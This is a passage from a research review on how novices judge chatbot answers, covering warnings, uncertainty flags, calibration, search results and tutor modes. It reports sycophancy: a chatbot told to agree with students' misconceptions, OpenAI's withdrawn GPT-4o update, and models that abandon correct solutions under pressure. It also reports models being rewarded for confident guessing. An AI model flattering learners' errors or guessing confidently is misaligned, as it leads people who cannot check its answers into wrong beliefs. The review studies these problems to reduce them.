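In one experiment with adults, however, a general warning did slightly more than that. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 Americans to rate the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5 to general questions. Six answers were true. The researchers had prompted the model to include subtle fabrications in another six and obvious ones in the remaining six. One question was about the colour of the sun seen from space. The true answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the obviously false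 one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies kept this secret.

For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale, where 5 means completely accurate.

| | True answers | Subtly false | Obviously false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
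| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so participants distinguished them slightly better. The gap between ratings of true and subtly false answers grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. The experiment was large enough that the warning is unlikely to have lowered ratings of true answers by more than about 0.08 points. Even with the warning, participants recognised only 32% of the subtle fabrications, compared with 25% without it, and 57% of the obvious ones, compared with 48%. Participants who saw the warning were just as willing as the others to like and share false answers.

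The warning was the same for every answer, so participants must have used what they already knew to decide which ones to doubt. Someone who half remembers that the sun looks white from space may need only a reminder to think about it. Nahar and colleagues point out that more motivation to find errors won't help people who lack the ability or knowledge to spot them, and that their participants may have been better than most at telling truth from falsehood. Someone new to a topic has less knowledge to draw on, so the same warning might only make her doubt every answer.

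Two thirds of the answers were false, far more than students normally see. The researchers modelled their warning on the one ChatGPT displayed in 2023, and participants saw it for about a quarter of an hour. Students who have seen such a notice every day for years may no longer read it.

### A disclaimer compared with more elaborate changes

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of changing advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 American adults, with an average age of 43.5, and analysed results from 397. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then read the advice and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often.

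One group saw the ordinary advice, and a second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group received an argument or a calculation that pointed to the answer but left participants to take the last step.

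On the logic questions, only the disclaimer clearly helped. Participants who saw it were better at telling good advice from bad, following good advice more often and bad advice less often than those who saw ordinary advice. Participants who saw highlighting or unstated answers followed bad advice less often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, though the latter change was not statistically significant. This looks more like general caution than better discrimination. On the jars, none of the changes made reliance more appropriate.

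The study's main measure is the share of good advice people follow divided by the share of bad advice they follow. This ratio can rise just because people become more cautious. The invented students A and B differed almost only in caution, yet A's ratio is about 1.2 and B's is 1.75. The result for the disclaimer is more convincing than the ratio because people made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

The result is still modest. Each group made only about 170 relevant decisions, all on the same two logic questions, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants also tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after making the right choice.

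Results may have differed between the tasks because participants reminded to verify an argument could go back to the question and look for a flaw, while those looking at a photograph of a jar could not count the beans hidden in the middle. A disclaimer may therefore be much less useful to a student who cannot follow the reasoning than to one who can.

Highlighting may mark a word because the model is unsure whether to write "large" or "big", even when the model is quite sure of the fact. Highlighting may also leave a false statement unmarked because the model is sure of it.

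Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see all the time, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users or in short sessions, such as when students use a tutoring chatbot occasionally. They also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on wrong guidance. Their own experiment took each participant about ten minutes, so it could not test whether the benefit lasts.

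### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, published by Tiffany Li and colleagues in April 2026, follows up the statistics lesson in which learners missed most of a chatbot's errors. It was again a quasi-experiment with people learning a scientific or technical subject. One version of the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply.

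Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from this chatbot, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The abstract doesn't give the number of learners or the size of the effects, so it is unclear how much over-reliance fell.

The chatbot expressed uncertainty about right and wrong answers alike, so this could not help learners tell which were wrong. Learners most likely became more cautious about all of its answers, which fits with what Li and colleagues call "chatbot disuse". Learners who stop using a chatbot avoid its errors but also lose its correct explanations, which could be why the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers suggest making the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty more credible and finding ways to keep learners engaged when they turn away from it.

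The wording may also matter. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with its answers less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect these weaker effects, so it does not establish that the first person works better.

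Greater accuracy in such an experiment does not prove better discrimination either, because accuracy also depends on how many answers are wrong. If half the answers were wrong, the cautious student B would make more correct decisions than student A (65% against 57.5%) without being any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*U-Lens* (2026), a study of how to help users deal with uncertainty in long replies, notes that earlier research has also varied how strongly a system expresses doubt and how much of the text the doubt covers. A single "I'm not sure" at the top of a long explanation doesn't show which sentence is doubtful. A novice would have trouble working that out, and might distrust the sound parts along with the weak one.

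### Doubt that varies with the answer

Expressed uncertainty can help users tell right answers from wrong ones if a chatbot's answers express more doubt when they are more likely to be wrong. UC Irvine (2025) reports that a study led by Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the university, found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. According to Steyvers, models can be trained to give explanations that convey their uncertainty, and these help users distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. He separates the calibration gap, between models' knowledge and people's estimate of it, from the discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

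An invented example shows how much a novice could gain from a chatbot's expressions of doubt. The chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and expresses doubt about 8 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. A student who knows nothing about the subject rejects the answers it doubts and accepts the rest. She therefore accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, for a d′ of about 2.0, which comes entirely from the chatbot's doubts. If it expressed doubt about every answer, or about answers chosen at random, the same strategy would give her a d′ of zero.

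She would still accept the five wrong answers that sounded sure, and might trust them more because the chatbot had expressed doubt about other answers. These five may include errors like the ones GPT-5.1 repeated on every attempt in mechanics, because a measure of doubt based on how much a model's answers vary would show no doubt about them.

Students have to notice when a chatbot expresses doubt and act on it. Grace Li and colleagues recorded what the high school students in Chicago did when they asked the chatbot directly about current events before their lesson on hallucinations.

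| The chatbot's reply | Number of replies | Checked with another source |
|---|---|---|
| A plain answer | 16 | 3 |
| An answer that implied a limit to its knowledge | 6 | 3 |
| An answer that advised checking | 4 | 3 |

When the chatbot gave no answer, all the students looked elsewhere. Overall, they checked 6 of the 10 answers that came with some sign of doubt and 3 of the 16 that did not. If every reply were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker than that because the same students appear several times in the table.

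Comparing how individual students treated different answers supports the same conclusion. Students who used the chatbot for every question checked only the answers that expressed doubt. One student accepted its wrong answer about Luka Dončić's team, which it gave without a caveat, but checked another answer that mentioned the knowledge cutoff. However, the researchers did not control which questions drew a cautious reply, so students may also have checked some answers because the question was obviously about a recent event.

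These students used the chatbot's tone to decide which answers to check. This helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if the cautious answers are wrong more often than the plain ones. It can fail when the chatbot states an error plainly, as it did about Dončić, because a student who relies on signs of doubt has no reason to check. Checking was also easy, since a quick web search could settle most of the questions.

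### Shorter replies

Tiffany Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter replies. Learners who used it were better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, but they did not consult other resources more often.

Suppose a chatbot tells a statistics student that a new teaching method had no significant effect in a small trial and therefore doesn't work. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The student may notice the error if the reply contains only the evidence and the conclusion. If definitions and a worked example separate the two by several paragraphs, she has to remember the evidence when she reaches the conclusion. Li and colleagues mention cognitive overload as one reason learners miss chatbots' errors.

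This is better evidence of improved discrimination than the result for the always-uncertain chatbot. Shorter text gives learners no general reason to be suspicious, and if it had merely made them so, they should have reported other kinds of error more often too. A full test would also need to show that learners did not reject more correct reasoning, because a brief reply may leave out a step that a novice needs, and she might then mistake a sound argument for a fallacy.

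Shorter replies are also unlikely to help learners catch a plain factual error. A wrong formula looks no more suspicious in a short reply than in a long one, and a learner who doesn't know the right formula has to look it up to notice the mistake. The learners who got shorter replies apparently didn't look things up any more often than the others.

### Search results beside the answer

Showing search results gives users something to compare the answer with. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this with 560 American adults. Each participant rated nine answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now old models. As in the experiment with warnings, a third of the answers were true, a third subtly false and a third obviously false.

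One question was what happens if you swallow chewing gum. The true answer was that it generally passes through the body. The subtly false answer added that it can often block the intestines. The obviously false answer was that gum wraps around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the answers, see them with the top three Google results, or search for themselves. Those who searched could use or change a query the researchers had already typed, and had to upload a screenshot of the results. The table gives the average accuracy ratings out of 5.

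| | True answers | Subtly false | Obviously false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search helped participants tell true answers from false ones. Compared with people who had no search results, those who saw results beside the answers rated false answers lower and true answers about the same. Those who searched for themselves rated false answers lower and true answers higher, so a general increase in caution cannot explain the change. The gap between ratings of true and subtly false answers was 0.32 points without results, 0.62 with results beside the answers, and 0.74 for participants who searched for themselves.

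The quality of the results probably explains much of this. About 91% of the searches, whoever ran them, returned at least one correct answer. It is less clear why people's own searches raised their belief in true answers when ready-made results did not. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI presents evidence for its own answer. Participants who searched were also more confident in their ratings of true answers.

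Subtle errors remained hard to catch even with search results, and participants rated subtly false answers above the middle of the scale on average. For example, a reader can confirm from the first result that gum passes through the body and still overlook the false claim about blockages in the next sentence.

People who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a short questionnaire, rated the obvious fabrications lower than other people did, but not the subtle ones. They were also more confident in their ratings of every type of answer. As with the warnings, wanting to be careful seems to help only when people can recognise the error.

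Search results also lowered participants' opinion of the model, from an average of 3.55 out of 5 to about 3.3. The lower opinion was justified, since two thirds of the model's answers were false, but it gives developers a reason to hesitate before adding a feature that makes their product's errors easier to see.

Novices find it easier to compare an answer with a good source than to judge it from their own knowledge, so this approach suits students better than a general warning. It works best for facts that are already written down. A search for a mechanics homework problem may find the right formula but not the particular calculation, and a student who cannot follow the calculation will still have trouble judging it.

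The experiment also required one group to search and showed search results to another, so it did not test how often people would search by choice. Many of the chemistry students in Michigan left in invented references even though their assignment required them to check. Showing results automatically removes the need to search, but a student in a hurry can ignore them as easily as a warning.

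## Designing a model for users who cannot check its answers

Developers cannot give novices the knowledge to judge an answer, but they can design the chatbot to show which answers to check. To do this, the chatbot must signal doubt selectively. A student in a hurry, for example, would probably pay more attention to search results if they appeared only beside doubtful answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives a student 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 125 of the 1,000 as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones.

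| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| All answers | 50 | 950 | 5% |

A flagged answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. The student could find 30 errors by checking the 125 flagged answers. If the chatbot put a warning on every answer, she would have to check about 600 to find as many, because she couldn't use the warnings to decide which answers to check first.

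The flag is a reason to check an answer, not to reject it. About three quarters of the flagged answers are right, and a student who rejected them all would make 885 sound decisions, compared with 950 for one who accepted everything. The high school students in Chicago checked 6 of the 10 answers that came with some sign of doubt. At that rate, a student would check 75 flagged answers and find 18 errors, while a student who checked 75 answers at random would find about four errors.

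Flags become harder to get right as models improve. If only 1% of answers were wrong and the chatbot still flagged 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, about 94% of its flags would be false alarms, and students might start to ignore them. Developers therefore have to reduce false alarms as they reduce errors.

### Whether models can tell which answers are doubtful

A model can selectively flag doubtful answers only if it is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. It graded these probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that says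 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses among four options and says 25% each time averages 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or at least 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. That could be a problem for students on free plans, which tend to run smaller models.

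A model can have a good Brier score without being able to pick out its own errors. A model that was right 97% of the time and always gave a probability of 97% would score about 0.03, but its probabilities would not help a user tell which answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's probabilities did help, because its answers were right more often when it gave a higher probability. But half of the questions were about details such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter* or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid, so the results may not apply to homework.

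A model's stated confidence can be less accurate than its internal probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while estimates based on their internal probabilities were off by 3 to 11 points. The researchers had first adjusted the internal estimates, which probably explains part of the difference, but a developer could do the same before deciding which answers to flag.

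### Why models guess, and what has changed

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers reward models for guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Training may also make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers less reliable. Before OpenAI refined GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. They matched less closely afterwards.

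Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9. They stress that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

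Some tests now penalise wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise a model for declining, so scores run from −100 to 100. When it appeared in November 2025, the best of 40 models scored 13 and only four scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, yet its leading score is 54.

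The best model for an expert on this test may not be the best for a novice. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the top score, appears to have answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, and to have declined most of the rest. When Carbon gave an answer, it was therefore wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 24% for Fable. Someone who can check answers might prefer Fable because it knows more. A novice who accepts whatever she reads would be better off with Carbon. (These are difficult factual questions, so both error rates are far higher than on school science.)

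Telling a model to be careful does not necessarily make it selective about which questions it answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the scoring rule to 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. A developer who only tells a small model to admit doubt may get the same indiscriminate caution that a general warning can produce in students.

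Leading models respond better to confidence requirements, but still not well enough. Moon reports that in a 2026 follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more questions as the required confidence rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

Moon also tried a simple rule outside the model that let an answer through only if its estimated probability of being right was high enough. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the rule did worse at the 75% threshold than the instruction to answer or abstain. Developers would probably have to tune flags for students on actual schoolwork, perhaps separately for each subject.

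Students may not welcome a chatbot that admits ignorance. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) describe a pilot study in which students judged a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student praised the answer because it "gave a detailed response".

### Agreeing with a beginner's mistake

Beginners often include a guess in their question. If the guess is wrong, a sycophantic chatbot accepts it and helps them solve the wrong problem. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested this with 24 undergraduates aged 20 to 23 who knew the basics of machine learning. The students tried to improve two faulty machine learning programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. They used a chatbot that agreed with their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that usually corrected them for the other.

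Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. In both, a separate step with access to the solutions first listed any misconceptions in the student's message. The only difference was that the researchers instructed one chatbot to agree.

Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the agreeable one (p = .003). They spent about 47% of their time acting on unhelpful advice when using the agreeable chatbot, and 3% when using the corrective one. Students' mistaken beliefs about the programs weakened after they used the corrective chatbot but not after they used the agreeable one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly.

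Most students (17 of 24) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some thought they had asked one of the chatbots worse questions. A student who had followed the agreeable chatbot down a dead end said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Ordinary chatbots probably do less harm than the one the researchers designed to agree with students. The researchers also asked students to write down their guesses first, because the two chatbots behaved much alike in pilot tests when students asked open questions. The corrective chatbot had more information than an ordinary one, since its list of misconceptions came from a step with access to the solutions.

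Developers cannot rely on users to report the problem. Bo and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The students in the experiment liked both chatbots about equally, so a developer relying on their ratings would have had little reason to avoid the harmful one.

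In the experiment, GPT-4.1 also tended to correct the student's misconceptions without being told to, once it had a list of them. A developer could therefore have a model solve the problem independently and compare its solution with the student's before replying. The model should then change its answer if the student gives a good reason, but not just because she objects. Some models fall far short of this standard. The weakest in the truss tests rejected half of the correct solutions that a student insisted were wrong.

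Correction does not always work. One student believed that a program could not be overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely) because it used only six features. The corrective chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the explanation and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

### Counter-arguments for users who trust too much

A chatbot could also adapt its replies to how much the user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this on adults with degrees who answered school science questions and on doctors who made diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

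In the preliminary study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In later experiments, some participants saw a brief argument against the AI's answer whenever their trust was above 8. For example, they might read that bronchitis was the likely diagnosis but that there was a reason to suspect something else. These counter-arguments reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10 to 23%, depending on the task. Participants whose trust was below 5 did better when they saw an explanation that supported the answer.

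Showing counter-arguments every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, participants with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none.

The researchers then tried both kinds of explanation with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old. Thirty people used an ordinary version, and thirty used one that adapted to their trust. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

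| | Ordinary version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right answers rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was above 8 or below 5 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The adaptive version reduced both kinds of mistake, so it did more than make people more or less cautious. This may be partly because it showed a counter-argument only when the model's own attempts at a question disagreed. The model worked through each question ten times, and the counter-argument came from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, the user saw no counter-argument, even if the answer was wrong.

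This design would be hard to use in a homework chatbot, because the student's level of trust would be unknown. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's interactions with the AI, and none reliably identified moments of very high or low trust. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which students at home rarely do.

High trust is sometimes justified. The simulated AI in the main experiments was right only 64 to 71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 out of 10 was too high. If a chatbot gets 97% of school science questions right, the same rating is about right, and most counter-arguments would undermine correct answers. The chatbot's uncertainty about an answer is probably a better trigger for showing counter-arguments than the student's trust. Students can also ask for counter-arguments themselves. Wineburg and Ziv cite the information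 literacy expert Mike Caulfield, who has shown that chatbots often give better replies when asked to weigh the evidence for and against a claim.

A simpler change also helped. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance. The wait requires no argument from the model, but a student who asks twenty questions in an evening might find it irritating.

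### Tutor modes that start with hints

Companies have put more visible effort into tutor modes, which ask questions and give hints before answers. Google's version, Guided Learning, takes students through a problem in steps. On 3 November 2026, Google announced that it was adding the feature to Google Classroom worldwide and testing it in Search at selected American schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). The company's own announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), presents Guided Learning as a way to foster critical thinking and also describes new controls for schools.

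Jiang (2026) reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that Google had opened its Gemini chatbot to school pupils of all ages in August. After a backlash, Google will now make Guided Learning the default chatbot in Google Classroom, according to Meltzer (2026) in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*, although districts that want to ban AI entirely may face a difficult trade-off.

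OpenAI and Anthropic introduced comparable modes for ChatGPT and Claude in 2025. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* describes a newer ChatGPT feature for teenagers that declines to do their homework.

These modes are mainly meant to help students learn, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In the Turkish trial, the version that gave hints avoided the harm done by the ordinary chatbot but did not improve exam scores. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study in which a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle school pupils with mathematics, and another in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

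Tutor modes do not make the model more accurate, and their hints can be wrong. These modes might still help students calibrate their trust by getting them to attempt the problem first, but a student who gets stuck because of a wrong hint might also blame herself.

### How often students follow the hints

Tutor modes work only if students go along with them. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether students do. They report 9,490 chats from nine collections, but the chats in their results table add up to 9,098. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score how far students followed the tutor's lead, from −1 (the student set the direction) to +1 (the student followed the tutor).

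Most of the chats came from collections that researchers use to develop and test AI tutors. In several of these collections, a language model played the student. Only 1,001 chats were between real students and a chatbot instructed to guide them.

| Type of chat | Chats | Average score in each collection |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring examples for developing and testing AI tutors | 6,283 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
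| Real students, chatbot told to guide them | 1,001 | 0.30, 0.36 and 0.68 |
| Real students, ordinary chatbot | 1,814 | −0.07 and −0.02 |

The 0.68 comes from 162 chats that the learning site Khan Academy had selected as good examples. In the other two collections of guided chats, both from university students, students followed the tutor much less than the development examples would suggest. In one chat, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, then gave it.

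The averages are still above zero, so students followed the guidance more often than they overrode it. The study does not report what share of students bypassed the hints. The scores are approximate, since two human reviewers agreed with 79% of those they checked.

A low score does not always mean that a student was avoiding work. On a poster about the study, Neagu and colleagues describe a tutor that asked a student to recall the quadratic formula. The student asked whether another method would work, which was a sensible question, but scored −0.5. Another student received a full solution and replied with their own results, perhaps to check them, and scored −1. Both were arguably doing what a teacher would want.

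### Whether friction drives students away

A reasonable worry is that a student whose chatbot answers a question with another question can open a different chatbot, which may have neither hints nor flags. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) reports a University of Southern California study in which most students used tools like ChatGPT as a shortcut unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use. But neither this finding nor the bypassed hints show how many students switch tools.

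The strength of the objection depends on how much the design slows students down. In the flagging example, 875 of the 1,000 answers carry no flag, and a student who ignores the flags on the other 125 still gets every answer immediately, so she has little reason to leave. She has more reason to leave a chatbot that sounds unsure every time, and learners in the statistics experiment did turn away from one.

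Hints take students more time, so developers have to use them more carefully. Neagu and colleagues point out that a guiding question can help a student who is working through a difficulty but frustrate one who has been stuck for hours. A tutor could give the full answer once a student has made a serious attempt, or immediately if she only wants to check finished work. If tutor mode is the default, as Google plans for Classroom, students do not have to choose it, but this does not affect the other chatbots on their phones.

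### Putting the parts together

Suppose a student working on a question about a drug trial misstates what a p-value means and asks for help with the next step. A model designed for novices would work out what the p-value means before considering her definition, tell her plainly that her definition is wrong, and ask a question that leads her to the right one. If it then quoted a figure it was unsure of from a real drug trial, it would flag the figure and link to a source.

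The evidence for each part comes from different people.

| Behaviour | Who took part in the research | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging only doubtful answers | High school students in Chicago, who checked more when a reply expressed doubt, though nobody controlled which replies did | That flags help novices tell right answers from wrong ones in their own work |
| Correcting misconceptions | 24 undergraduates in a controlled experiment | That the benefit is similar for younger students, other subjects and ordinary chatbots |
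| Giving a counter-argument | Adults with degrees and doctors | That it helps students, and that the model's doubt is a better trigger than the user's trust |
| Giving hints before answers | School and university students, with mixed results for learning | That hints improve students' judgment of the answers they later receive |

A tutoring model that gives hints towards an answer it is unsure of could lead a student, step by step, to a wrong result that she believes she found herself. When its attempts at a problem produce different answers, the model should probably stop giving hints, show her the conflicting solutions and send her to a textbook or a teacher.
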